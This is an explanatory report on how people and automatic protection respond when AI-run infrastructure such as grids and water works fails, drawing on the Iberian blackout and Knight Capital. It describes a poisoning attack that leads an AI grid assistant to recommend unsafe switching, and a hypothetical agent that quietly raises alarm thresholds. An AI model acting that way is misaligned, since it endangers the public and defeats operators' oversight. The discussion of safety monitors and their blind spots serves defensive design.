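# Emergency response to failures of AI-operated critical infrastructure

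## AI in critical infrastructure and the people who respond when it fails

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose loss would seriously harm a society, such as electricity, water, transport, communications and payments. The people who run many of these systems now use artificial intelligence (AI) for advice, and in a few places AI operates the equipment itself. When an AI system that operates equipment fails, somebody has to notice, take over, and keep the service running or restore it. How long they have depends on the equipment and on how much authority the operator had given the AI system.

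Governments define critical infrastructure differently. A 2022 European Union directive lists eleven sectors, including energy, transport, drinking water, health, banking and digital infrastructure, according to Sharma and Pursiainen's *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026). The United States considers a system critical if its loss would significantly damage national security, the economy, public health or safety. Private companies make up 80 percent of the owners and operators of American critical infrastructure, according to OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things*, so the first people to respond to a failure are usually a company's own staff.

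Operational technology is the computers and controllers that run physical equipment, such as a programmable controller that opens a valve, but not office systems such as billing. Engineers often picture a plant's computers as a stack, with sensors, valves and motors at the bottom, followed by local controllers, supervisory systems with the screens that operators watch, site-wide systems, and the business network at the top. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) uses this stack to show where AI fits. Nine agencies from seven countries produced the guidance, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart. Models that predict a number or flag an anomaly typically sit in the lower levels. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, typically sit in the business network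 and work on data exported from the plant. The level matters because an error near the bottom moves a valve, while an error at the top produces a bad report.

### From advice to control

An AI system that forecasts tomorrow's electricity demand only recommends, because a person reads the forecast and decides how much power to buy. An AI system that sets the chemical dose at a water works while a shift team watches acts under supervision. An AI system that balances load on a grid within milliseconds acts alone, because no person could follow it. A service is AI-advised if the AI system only recommends, and AI-operated if the AI system issues commands to equipment without a person approving each one, whether or not anyone is watching.

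Sharma and Pursiainen, both at the Arctic University of Norway, divide the ground more finely, into four modes of human oversight.

| Mode | What people do | Where it fits, per Sharma and Pursiainen |
|---|---|---|
| Human out of the loop | Nothing routinely; preset safety limits and fallbacks bound the system | Millisecond load balancing; stopping a cascade of electrical failures |
| Human on the loop | Watch, and interrupt or take back control if needed | Steady operation; predictive maintenance |
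| Human in the loop | Approve each high-impact action before it happens | Restoring service; reconfiguring a network |
| Human in command | Set the goals, the limits and the thresholds for escalation | Crisis management; disaster recovery |

Sharma and Pursiainen regard the line between "on" and "in" the loop as the crucial one. It matters for emergency response because nothing happens if a person in the loop is asleep, distracted or confused, whereas the AI system carries on if a person on the loop is asleep. The same plant may use several modes at once, or switch between them as conditions change.

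The scheme is a proposal based on earlier literature and technical standards, and the paper does not test whether a person on the loop manages to step in. The scheme would give AI more autonomy only if people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take back control in time. The EU's AI Act of 2024 takes a similar approach. It permits fully automated operation, but its duties for high-risk systems, which do not yet apply, include designing the system so that people can oversee it and building in limits that it cannot override.

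### What operators had deployed by late 2026

Most AI use in the power sector is forecasting and advice. South Carolina's state-owned utility Santee Cooper announced in September 2026 that it would use Google's WeatherNext 2 model to predict demand, Utility Dive (2026) reported. A one-degree error in the temperature forecast can put the utility's predicted demand off by about 100 megawatts, and covering a shortfall with emergency power can cost up to $100,000 an hour. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, uses AI for customer service, inspections and spotting equipment problems early. The New York Power Authority uses it to read drone images of vegetation near its lines. Portland General Electric used software from the start-up GridCARE to find more than 80 megawatts of spare grid capacity for new data centres. In all of these cases, the output affects equipment only if a person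 acts on it.

Santee Cooper also plans to let AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, run some processes, but it declined to say which ones. Larson reported in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026) that the US Department of Energy is funding tools that would support grid operators in real time.

Software from the company Emerald AI has a more direct role in control. It slows, pauses or moves computing work in data centres when a utility asks them to reduce demand, and in a British test it cut an AI data centre's load by more than a third in under a minute. The company says that utilities keep full authority over dispatch and that both sides agree the limits in advance. Silicon Valley Power, a utility preparing a pilot with the software, still wants complete control of the circuit breaker feeding the data centre, which works whatever state the software is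 in. Its chief operating officer called that condition non-negotiable.

Direct control by AI is rarer. *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026), by the chief executive of Dragos, a company that secures industrial systems, describes early adopters moving AI into the control loop. It mentions serious discussions and some early deployments of AI agents making decisions in battery, solar and wind farms and in mining, but it names no sites.

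The best-documented case is K-water, South Korea's state water company. According to its *AI Water Treatment Plant*, K-water completed a pilot at its Hwaseong treatment plant in April 2022 and planned to extend the system to 43 plants by the end of 2024. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant*, a company presentation (Shin, 2025), lists all 43 as established and describes AI control of all eight treatment processes, from the intake valves to the ozone dose. For chemical dosing, the software reads the temperature, acidity, cloudiness and conductivity of the incoming water and classifies it as one of ten types. It then predicts how much coagulant (the chemical that makes dirt clump together and settle) the water needs and sets the dosing equipment. It repeats this analysis every one to five minutes. The plant's energy and maintenance software, by K-water's description, suggests plans and likely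 faults, so AI at the same site both controls equipment and gives advice.

According to the Tokyo Metropolitan Government, the Hwaseong plant can treat 260,000 cubic metres a day and still has 25 employees, who work two shifts in teams of four but have little involvement in setting dosing rates. AWWA (2025) likewise described AI running the valves, dosing and filtration when leaders of the American Water Works Association visited in November 2025. The system's savings are less certain. Shin credits it with 4 percent less chemical use at Hwaseong, while a World Economic Forum award citation, quoted in Aquatech's *K-Water teams up with OpenAI for water management*, credits K-water with 19 percent less, along with 42 percent better labour efficiency. Both sets of figures measure cost, but for planning an emergency response it would be more useful to know how often the shift team has had to overrule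 the AI.

The oil company Aramco and the automation firm Yokogawa put several AI agents in direct control of acid gas removal at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, according to Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025). This process uses a liquid called amine to strip hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide out of raw gas. Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator of the plant, checked their reliability, and introduced them in three phases, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*. It also connected them to the existing control system so that the plant's older safety functions stayed in place. Cook (2025) reports that the plant used 10 to 15 percent less amine and steam and about 5 percent less power, and needed less manual intervention.

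Transport and communications have fewer named cases of AI controlling a whole network. HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure* describes in general terms transport systems that use AI to coordinate traffic and predict disruptions. Sharma and Pursiainen point to autonomous road vehicles and ships, and to robots that inspect pipes, subsea equipment and other assets. A vehicle that fails in traffic can cause harm directly, while a failed inspection robot seldom interrupts service.

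Even regulators lack a full count of the ways utilities use AI. In September 2026, the New York Public Service Commission opened an inquiry and ordered utilities to file a complete inventory because the extent of their AI use, it said, "remains unclear".

### How such a system can fail

Few failures of AI-run infrastructure are on public record, so the types below come mostly from guidance and analysis, with invented examples where a concrete case helps.

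Unfamiliar conditions are the problem discussed most often in this literature. A learned model reproduces patterns in its training data. Outside those patterns, according to Sharma and Pursiainen, the system may do nothing, repeat an earlier response, fall back on a brittle routine or behave erratically. K-water trains its process models on one to three years of plant data, which will probably not include a once-in-twenty-years flood. During such a flood, the software would still have to assign the water to one of its ten types. Drift is a slower version of the same fault, in which the plant or its surroundings change until the model no longer fits them.

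Bad sensor data can cause an otherwise sound model to produce wrong outputs. If dirt on an instrument makes cloudy water read as clear, the AI system will calculate the dose for clear water. CISA recommends training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, including separate sensors and their own senses.

Some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection, and many AI products run on a vendor's or cloud company's computers. An outage there can disable the AI even when all the equipment on site is working. Dragos notes that an application can also disappear suddenly if its vendor goes bankrupt or is bought by a company that discontinues the product. The plant then needs a manual fallback that lets it run without the AI, perhaps at reduced capacity.

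A faulty update changes the behaviour of a system that worked the day before, and it can do so at many organisations at once. In *SoK*, a review from Australia's national science agency, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) count update channels as part of the AI supply chain and warn that a compromise in that chain can expose otherwise independent organisations together. A vendor's honest mistake would spread by the same route.

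The review also works through an attack on an imaginary grid company whose AI assistant helps operators diagnose incidents. The attacker corrupts a source that the assistant consults, such as a manual or a vendor's advisory, without touching the grid itself. During a stressful incident, the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action that looks like normal procedure, and a tired operator short of time accepts it. The action strains neighbouring systems, and other tools reuse the false information, which delays containment. Although the system is only AI-advised, the human approval step fails because the operator has no quick way to tell that the advice is bad.

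The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* (November 2026) states that attackers, too, already use AI to find weaknesses and target industrial controllers faster than traditional defences can keep up. The report is based on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants.

An AI agent can exceed its task without any attacker. An agent asked to reduce nuisance alarms could do so by raising the alarm thresholds so far that they no longer protect anything. Tight permissions would prevent this, but they are often missing. In a survey of 1,889 organisations across 60 industries by the security firm Netwrix, reported by Utility Dive in June 2026, 72 percent said that their accounts had excessive permissions or that they were unsure what the permissions were. The survey covers business in general, so it gives only a rough idea of practice inside plants.

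### Who responds, and in what order

Whether a response succeeds depends on the time available and the time required. The time available runs from the start of the failure until intervention can no longer prevent the harm. The time required is how long people need to notice the failure, diagnose it, decide what to do, act and see the action take effect. The layers of response differ mainly in how fast they can start.

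Automatic protection comes first, within milliseconds to seconds. It consists of simple fixed devices or rules that disconnect or limit equipment without waiting for a person, such as a relay that opens a breaker when the current is too high or a valve that releases pressure. It works without anyone knowing why the AI system went wrong. ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report, covers this use of non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment, and Fadhili is an example of it. On a power grid, this layer may be the only one quick enough. In the Iberian blackout of April 2025, a failure of a conventional grid, the final collapse took well under a minute.

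Control-room operators respond next, in seconds at best and often in minutes. They can override a command, switch the AI off or move the plant to manual control. Shin's presentation gives a rare figure for how quickly people do this work. When the incoming water changed suddenly, operators who relied on laboratory tests and reference tables took more than 30 minutes to adjust the dose. The figure comes from a company promoting its own automation, but it is plausible because laboratory tests take time.

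On-call engineers and vendors usually take anywhere from minutes to hours to respond. AI makes their role larger, because a shift operator can see that a dose is wrong but can seldom see why a model chose it. CISA advises utilities to agree on contract terms with vendors in advance, covering, among other things, control over when AI features can be disabled and the vendor's duty to disclose signs that its product may give improper advice. Without such terms, the engineer and the vendor may spend the first hour working out which of them is responsible for the problem.

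Off-site teams, such as specialists from a sister company or a security firm, arrive or connect over hours or days. Government is generally the slowest to respond. It can coordinate several companies, ration a scarce service and order changes afterwards, but it rarely operates the equipment itself. A response team, in the strict sense of people whom an organisation has assigned and trained in advance to intervene, can belong to any of the human layers. The slower layers help only if a faster one has already limited the damage.

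### The argument over pace

On 3 December 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published the study *Load-Bearing*, which argues that American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard it. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) point out that AI is becoming essential to managing the grid, transport and communications, while AI itself depends on data centres, power, water and telecommunications. They expect AI to displace human labour gradually, leaving fewer opportunities for people to intervene in real time or reverse course. As a precedent, they cite the utilities that began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They argue that resilience must be built now, while heavy investment can cover its cost and before changing course becomes prohibitively expensive.

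The claim about fewer chances to intervene is a forecast, and the evidence for it is still thin. K-water's reported gain in labour efficiency points in that direction, but most American deployments are advisory and leave the operator in control. A regulator that is only now asking for an inventory cannot say how fast this is changing. The concern about safeguards has stronger support. One expert told Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI*, also finds that adoption is outpacing security monitoring in industrial systems, though Lee runs Dragos, which sells such monitoring.

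Utilities have their own reasons to adopt AI. They face rising demand, ageing equipment and a more complex grid, as POWER Magazine's *AI for Utilities* describes, and are accountable for both reliability and price. Better forecasts save money at Santee Cooper. K-water cites a shrinking population, human error and sudden pollution of its source water as reasons for using AI. Sean Burri, an engineer at Dominion Energy writing in a personal capacity in Utility Dive, agrees that AI has improved forecasts of demand and outage length. But Burri reports that projects succeeded only where staff understood the tools and managers changed their routines around them, and treats human oversight as part of what makes the technology work.

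In voluntary guidance, CISA and its partner agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. The agencies also say that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions. Hwaseong does not use a language model for dosing, but it does let software act every few minutes without approval, which is sensible because the old method took half an hour. If the software fails during a storm, a team of four has to return to that method while the water changes as fast as before, and with less recent practice at dosing by hand.

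## How fast failures spread and what automatic protection does first

The shift team at the Hwaseong treatment plant has longer to react than almost anyone on a power grid, because water spends hours in basins, filters and storage tanks before anyone drinks it. After a wrong dose, the team has time to take a sample and close a valve. On a grid, generation and consumption have to match from moment to moment, and the main buffer is the energy in the spinning rotors of large generators, which lasts seconds. An aircraft's buffer is its altitude, a reactor's is the water above its fuel, and a reservoir's is the space between the water and the top of the dam. The time available depends on how large the buffer is and how fast the failure uses it up.

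In the table below, the figures for Iberia and Knight Capital come from single events. The others are typical orders of magnitude, and the figures for a particular site can be very different.

| Failure | Time available | What acts first |
|---|---|---|
| Short circuit on a high-voltage line | Roughly 0.1 to 0.3 seconds before nearby generators can fall out of step | Relay and circuit breaker |
| Voltage collapse | 27 seconds from the first large disconnection in Iberia in 2025; minutes in slower cases | Voltage control at power stations, then relays and load shedding |
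| Runaway automated trading | Losses start at once; they mounted for 45 minutes at Knight Capital in 2012 | Order limits and trading halts, where they exist |
| Aircraft upset (loss of normal flight attitude) | Seconds near the ground; a few minutes from cruising height | Built-in flight limits on some aircraft, then the pilots |
| Loss of reactor cooling | Seconds to minutes after a large pipe break; hours if a reactor that has already shut down loses power for its pumps | Automatic shutdown and emergency cooling |
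| Wrong chemical dose in drinking water | Minutes at the dosing point; hours before the water reaches taps | Pump limits and alarms, then the shift team |
| Reservoir level out of range | Hours to days | Level switches and spillways, then operators |

Putting an AI system in control leaves the safety margin the same size, but a failure can use it up faster, because software that repeats its analysis every minute can repeat a wrong command just as often.

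### Relays and load shedding

A protective relay is a small device that measures one or two quantities, such as current or voltage, and compares them with a fixed threshold. If the value stays beyond the threshold for longer than a fixed delay, the relay signals a circuit breaker to open, which engineers call a trip. On a high-voltage line, a relay typically detects a short circuit within one or two cycles of the alternating current, which is 20 to 40 milliseconds on a European grid. The breaker interrupts the current a few hundredths of a second later, usually before the control-room screens have refreshed. Engineers stagger the delays so that the relay nearest the fault acts first and a more distant one acts only if the first fails. Most of the judgement goes into choosing the thresholds and delays, which engineers do months or years before a fault.

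Load shedding protects the grid as a whole by cutting off some consumers. When a large power station drops out, consumption exceeds generation, the remaining generators slow down, and the frequency falls below its normal 50 hertz. Relays measure the frequency and disconnect consumers in steps until the rest of the grid is back in balance. The method is crude, but it doesn't require diagnosing the fault, and blacking out some districts is better than losing the whole grid. In Spain the first steps, at 49.5 and 49.3 hertz, disconnect hydroelectric plants that are using electricity to pump water uphill. Other consumers follow from 49 hertz downwards, according to *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the national grid operator Red Eléctrica's own account of the blackout.

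### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power on 28 April 2025, even though relays and load shedding both operated. The blackout affected more than 50 million people, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. That article summarises an expert panel's final report, which ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published in March 2026.

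No AI system caused the blackout. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* lists causes including oscillations, gaps in voltage control, rapid cuts in output and generator disconnections, all on a grid with conventional automation. The Sun's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage* reported that the chair of ENTSO-E's board said nothing in the findings pointed to a cyber-attack.

The grid failed because its voltage rose too high. Operators control voltage mainly through reactive power, the part of the electrical flow that swings back and forth as electric and magnetic fields build up and fade, without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Lines absorb reactive power when heavily loaded and supply it when lightly loaded, so the voltage tends to rise when less power flows. To lower it, operators can rely on power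 stations to absorb reactive power, or they can connect shunt reactors, which are large coils built for that purpose.

In Spain, the margin between normal operation and forced disconnection was very small or non-existent, according to Power Magazine. The main network has a nominal voltage of 400 kilovolts (kV), and most of Europe keeps the actual voltage between 380 and 420 kV. Spanish rules allowed up to 435 kV, but power stations had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they were commissioned.

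#### Half an hour of successful work

At 12:03, power and voltage across Iberia began to swing about 0.6 times a second. Red Eléctrica traced the swing to a solar plant in the province of Badajoz and suspected a malfunction in the plant's controls, but left it to the plant's owner to explain the cause. From 12:19 to 12:22 there was a slower swing, in which Iberia oscillated in opposition to the rest of the continental grid.

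Control rooms in Spain and France followed a protocol they had agreed in advance. They brought extra lines into service, reduced the flow between the two countries and set the direct-current link between them to a fixed power (Gouverneur, 2025, *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*). Over the two episodes they cut scheduled exports to France from 2,300 to 1,000 megawatts. The swings died away both times, and the panel judged the measures successful. The measures may only partly explain why the first swing stopped, because Red Eléctrica also reports that it stopped once the solar plant steadied.

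The same measures raised the voltage. With lower exports, the long lines towards France carried less power and supplied more reactive power. Red Eléctrica had also made the cuts through a national market that picks the cheapest offers, which came mostly from solar plants in the south. Under the rules of the time, such plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage, so they absorbed less when they generated less.

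#### Why the reactors were not connected

At 12:32, Spain had about 58 percent of its shunt-reactor capacity connected, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). Operators had disconnected part of the rest to raise the voltage after the swings pulled it as low as 375 kV at some substations. At 12:22 they began reconnecting reactors as the voltage recovered, which helped stabilise it for the next ten minutes.

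For each of these steps, a person had to decide whether another reactor was needed and where, and then carry out the switching. That was fast enough while the voltage drifted over minutes, but after 12:32 it rose within seconds. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre España said that deciding on and carrying out manual switching takes too long for events this fast.

The operators had also asked for another power station that could actively control voltage. They chose a gas plant in Andalusia, which needed an hour and a half to start and would have reached its minimum output at 14:00.

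#### The last 84 seconds

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage is below 420 kV and the swings have gone. Large renewable plants start to reduce output by about 500 megawatts, and some small wind and solar units drop out. |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 megawatts of generation. |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants in Badajoz trip, with a loss of 727 megawatts. |
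| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces trip, with a loss of 928 megawatts. |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia starts to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and load shedding begins. |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France open, after those to Morocco. |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops, and the system collapses. |

Each trip raised the voltage and made the next trip more likely. The plants behind the Granada transformer had been absorbing reactive power, and when they tripped, the voltage at that substation rose from below 418 kV to 424 kV. The next two groups of trips had the same effect over a wider area. By 12:33:18 the voltage had passed 435 kV, the level at which some plants no longer had to stay connected, and the disconnections became self-sustaining.

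The first and second large trips were 19 seconds apart. An operator might have noticed an alarm in that time, but could hardly have worked out what it meant and switched in enough reactors. The final separation came less than eight seconds after the second trip.

Load shedding worked as designed: as the frequency fell through each threshold, relays disconnected about 2,000 megawatts of pumps and then other consumers. But the scheme was designed for a shortage of generation, and high voltage had caused this one. Disconnecting consumers reduces the load on the lines, which raises the voltage further. Red Eléctrica reports that the shedding spread the voltage problem from the south into the northern half of the country.

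The direct-current link to France made Spain's power shortage slightly worse. Operators had set it to fixed power to calm the swings, so it kept exporting 1,000 megawatts. In the panel's simulations, heavier spinning machinery, often proposed as a remedy, would not have kept Iberia synchronized with the rest of Europe. Restoring the transmission grid took until about 4 a.m. the next day.

The companies involved still dispute who should have provided more voltage control. Red Eléctrica (2026) blames conventional power stations that absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. It cites simulations, run by panel members from outside the company, in which compliance prevents the blackout. According to Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026), the association of large Spanish utilities blames Red Eléctrica for running the grid that day with the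 year's lowest level of conventional generation despite earlier warnings. The panel assigned no liability. On either account, the grid had too little equipment that would absorb reactive power immediately and automatically.

### Knight Capital and trading halts

Operators in Spain had no time to use the remaining shunt reactors, although they knew what the reactors do. Staff at the American broker Knight Capital had about 45 minutes but did not know what was wrong. Knight handled roughly a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, partly through an automated router that split customers' orders and sent them to exchanges. The router followed fixed rules and did not use AI.

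The US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes how Knight's order router failed. In July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but not the eighth, which still held a routine that Knight had stopped using in 2003. On 1 August, a marker in the new type of order activated the old routine. The routine no longer had a working check for when an order was complete, so it kept sending orders to the market after customers had received all their shares. The router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders, and Knight eventually lost over $460 million, or about $10 million for every minute the fault continued.

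Knight's staff had several chances to catch the failure. From about 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 emails that named the router and the error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When trading started, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account, but the account collected trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the position came from. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit, raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy.

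Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the router, so its technicians looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old routine on those servers as well.

The case shows that having time to respond is of little use without a diagnosis or a rule for stopping. A modest automatic limit would have needed neither. The account had a $2 million limit, but it was not connected to the router. The SEC also noted that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Elsewhere in the firm, some trading strategies already shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

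Exchanges also have automatic limits. American markets stop trading in all shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, stop again at 13 percent, and close for the day at 20 percent. A separate rule, which took effect after the Knight failure, keeps each share within a band around its recent average price. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

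A halt gives people time to examine a fast failure, and it can be short. During the crash of 6 May 2010, the price of the main US stock-index future stopped falling after trading paused for five seconds. A power grid cannot pause like this because its customers keep using electricity.

Trading halts depend on price moves, however, and a firm can ruin itself without moving prices very far. Knight's orders contributed to price moves of more than 10 percent in only 37 of the 154 stocks. Exchange-wide halts protect other investors from a crash, but a broker still needs limits on its own orders.

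### A simple controller that overrides a complex one

Relays and halts work by disconnecting something, but an AI system that runs a chemical process or a vehicle often needs gentler protection, because an abrupt stop can also cause damage. One option is to have a complex controller run the equipment and a simple one take over when the complex one brings it too close to a limit. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed this design, called Simplex, in the 1990s. Engineers also call the general approach run-time assurance.

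The design has three parts. The complex controller, which may be an AI system, normally runs the equipment because it performs better than the simple controller. The simple controller is small enough for engineers to prove how it will behave. A simple monitor checks the state of the equipment at short intervals and selects which controller is in charge.

The hard part is choosing when to switch, because equipment takes time to respond and switching at the safety limit would be too late. Engineers therefore work out a recoverable region, the set of states from which the simple controller could take over and keep the equipment within its limits. The monitor leaves the complex controller in charge only if every state the equipment could reach before the next check lies inside that region.

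In an invented example, a tank overflows at 5 metres and its level rises by at most 1 centimetre a second. The monitor checks the level every 5 seconds, and the inlet valve takes 15 seconds to close. The level could rise by 20 centimetres in those 20 seconds, so the limit for switching to the simple controller can be no higher than 4.8 metres. With a slower valve, the limit would have to be lower. A very cautious limit costs money, because the plant keeps switching to its less efficient controller unnecessarily.

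Like a relay, the monitor acts without diagnosing the fault. This makes the design attractive for learned models, because engineers can test such a model but can rarely prove how it will behave for every input. The older safety functions that Yokogawa kept around the AI agents at Fadhili follow the same principle, as does the circuit breaker that Silicon Valley Power insists on controlling.

The guarantee covers only the quantities in the engineers' calculation, and it holds only if the measurements are right. If the level sensor sticks at 3 metres, the monitor will allow the tank to overflow. A separate sensor for the monitor reduces that risk. A limit on commands also lets through any wrong command that falls within it. At a water works, a monitor could reject an absurd dose of coagulant but accept one that is normal for clear water and far too low when the incoming water is muddy.

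### Whether protection makes fast human response unnecessary

Because simple devices can act in milliseconds, an operator might conclude that nobody needs to intervene quickly, and part of the Iberian record supports this. Relays opened the alternating-current lines to France about two seconds after Iberia lost step with the rest of Europe, a decision no control room could have made in time. The rest of the continent had no significant disturbance, apart from a small area of south-west France.

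Automatic protection works well only against failures that its designers foresaw. Spain and Portugal had planned for a sudden loss of generation, and their load shedding would probably have been the right response to that. ENTSO-E describes their blackout as the first of its kind. The panel concluded that existing defence plans were "not sufficiently equipped to prevent a fast, overvoltage-induced cascading collapse" (quoted in Power Magazine). AI systems will add new ways to fail, and designers have less operating history from which to predict them.

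Badly set protection can also spread a failure, as it did in Spain. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the relay at the Granada transformer tripped because voltage was high on the transformer's lower-voltage side, while the main grid was at 417.9 kV, well within limits. Red Eléctrica infers that the transformer was still adjusted for the low voltages of a few minutes before.

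Other plants were set to disconnect at voltages that the rules required them to withstand. Some tripped instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass, or measured the voltage far from where they joined the grid. At least ten trips broke the applicable requirements, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. Red Eléctrica counts at least nine incorrect disconnections and points out that operators plan a grid to survive any single failure, but not that many.

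Red Eléctrica has an interest in that count because it shifts attention to the generators. The true number may never be known. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes a passage of the final report in which several plant owners told the panel that they had no fault recordings, which left the cause of some trips unidentified. The broad finding does not depend on the exact figure, since the panel itself named protection settings among the causes.

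Even a correctly set relay protects only the equipment it is attached to. Disconnecting a solar plant when the voltage is too high protects that plant, but when dozens disconnect together, the grid loses what was holding its voltage down. AI controllers could create a similar problem without any of them breaking a limit. Red Eléctrica notes that solar plants already change their output within seconds when market prices move, and that these jumps disturb the voltage. Dragos says some companies are starting to deploy AI agents that manage batteries and solar farms, and these agents would act through the same equipment. If many of them reacted to the same price signal, the monitor at each plant could detect no fault.

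Automatic protection replaces people in the last seconds, but it makes their work in the minutes before more important. Between 12:22 and 12:32, operators in Spain could still add reactors, and the panel's simulations suggest that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. But the voltage was within limits at that stage, and nobody knew how little time was left. The panel recommends that grid operators monitor their reserves of reactive power in real time and let reactors switch automatically. It also recommends regular joint drills and defence plans that respond to fast voltage changes.

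Some of the most useful human work takes even longer. Shortly after 11:00 that morning, voltage at some substations rose by about 30 kV in a few minutes, and two railway transformers near Zaragoza tripped although the main grid was within limits. Red Eléctrica later called this a prelude to what happened at other substations. The panel now recommends a routine check after every unexpected generator trip, which could reveal a wrong setting weeks before it matters.

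Correcting the weaknesses takes far longer than the collapse did. Since 17 March 2026, Spanish renewable plants that pass a technical test have been able to adjust voltage on real-time instructions from the grid operator, Red Eléctrica. By the end of October, 15 of the 32.5 gigawatts that could take part had qualified (Acosta, 2026, *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón*). Red Eléctrica has meanwhile scheduled more gas plants to keep the grid stable, which consumers ultimately pay for. It also proposed spending another €607 million on controlling voltage and oscillations, and the regulator responded by criticising its failure to carry out investments already planned (Monforte, 2026, *La CNMC critica la falta de ejecución de las inversiones planificadas*).

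## Calculating whether a person has enough time to act

Nuclear engineers must state in advance which actions they expect people to take in an accident and show that people can take them in time. They put these claims in the safety case, the documented argument that a plant is safe enough to run. To credit a human action means to count on it in that argument. The reactors in this section use conventional automation, not AI, but the method suits any equipment for which engineers can calculate how long a failure takes to cause harm.

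### The margin rule

The time available has to exceed the time required by a margin. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in the review guidance NRC (2016), expects a plant's owner to work out the two times separately. Engineers get the time available from a physical model of the plant, for example by calculating how long a tank of cooling water will last. For the time required, they list every step the crew has to take and time each one:

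time required = detection + diagnosis + decision + travel + execution + plant response

Detection ends when somebody notices the alarm, diagnosis ends when the crew knows what is wrong, and decision ends when the crew has chosen a procedure. Travel time is included if someone has to go elsewhere to act, such as to a valve in another building. Execution is the work at the switch or handwheel, and plant response is the delay before that work takes effect. If a pump takes four minutes to refill a vessel, an operator who starts it two minutes before the vessel runs dry is too late.

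The NRC sets conditions on the estimate so that an owner can't choose favourable assumptions. The owner has to assume the smallest crew the plant's licence allows and, if the action needs more people, include the time to call them in. The owner also has to assume that the crew uses only alarms, displays and controls that would still work during the event.

The NRC accepts a margin equal to the longest time a crew would need to recover from any single plausible mistake, though it does not set a fixed size. In an invented example, if the action takes 12 minutes and the worst plausible mistake adds another 8, the time available must be more than 20 minutes. If the gap between the time available and the time required is less than about 30 minutes, reviewers examine the claim more closely and expect the owner to have checked it by at least two methods.

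Regulators differ on when to start counting the time available to act. The Western European regulators' association counts from the event that starts the accident. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) counts from when the control room receives a signal that a safety system is needed, as its *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) explains. In many reactor faults, the two moments nearly coincide. In an AI-operated plant they could be far apart, because a controller might issue wrong but plausible commands for an hour without setting off an alarm. An owner who counted the time available from the failure, but the time the crew needs from the alarm, would overlook that hour.

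### The first 30 minutes

Many countries do not count on operator action in the first 30 minutes. ONR expects automatic systems alone to handle any fault that needs a response sooner. The Western European association uses the same figure, and guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency gives 30 minutes as an example for control-room actions and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant.

ONR describes the half-hour as a design principle. It was not derived by timing crews, but rests on the premise that operators are most likely to make mistakes just after a fault begins, when many alarms sound at once and they do not yet understand the situation. Designers must therefore install automatic systems large enough to last until the crew has had time to think. Operators may still act earlier. They can start a safety system before it starts automatically, or restore one that has failed, but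 the design should stop them from switching off one that the plant still needs.

ONR allows exceptions, such as for a crane driver reacting to an alarm. The driver is already handling the load, can recognise the few possible faults, and always responds by stopping. A shift team watching an AI controller meets few of these conditions because it is not handling the equipment itself, may never have seen the fault before, and cannot assume that stopping is safe.

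### ANSI/ANS-58.8 and the simulator data behind it

American engineers tried to replace the single figure with several. The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (ANSI/ANS-58.8, 1994) set minimum times that designers had to allow before they could count on an operator's action. *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2014) lists the values, which derive from simulator measurements made in 1984 by the manufacturer Westinghouse and the Electric Power Research Institute. The measurements pool similar tasks at different pressurised-water reactors. Each value is set so that about 95 in 100 responses should be at least that fast.

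| How often the event is expected | Diagnosis | Action | Total for one manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
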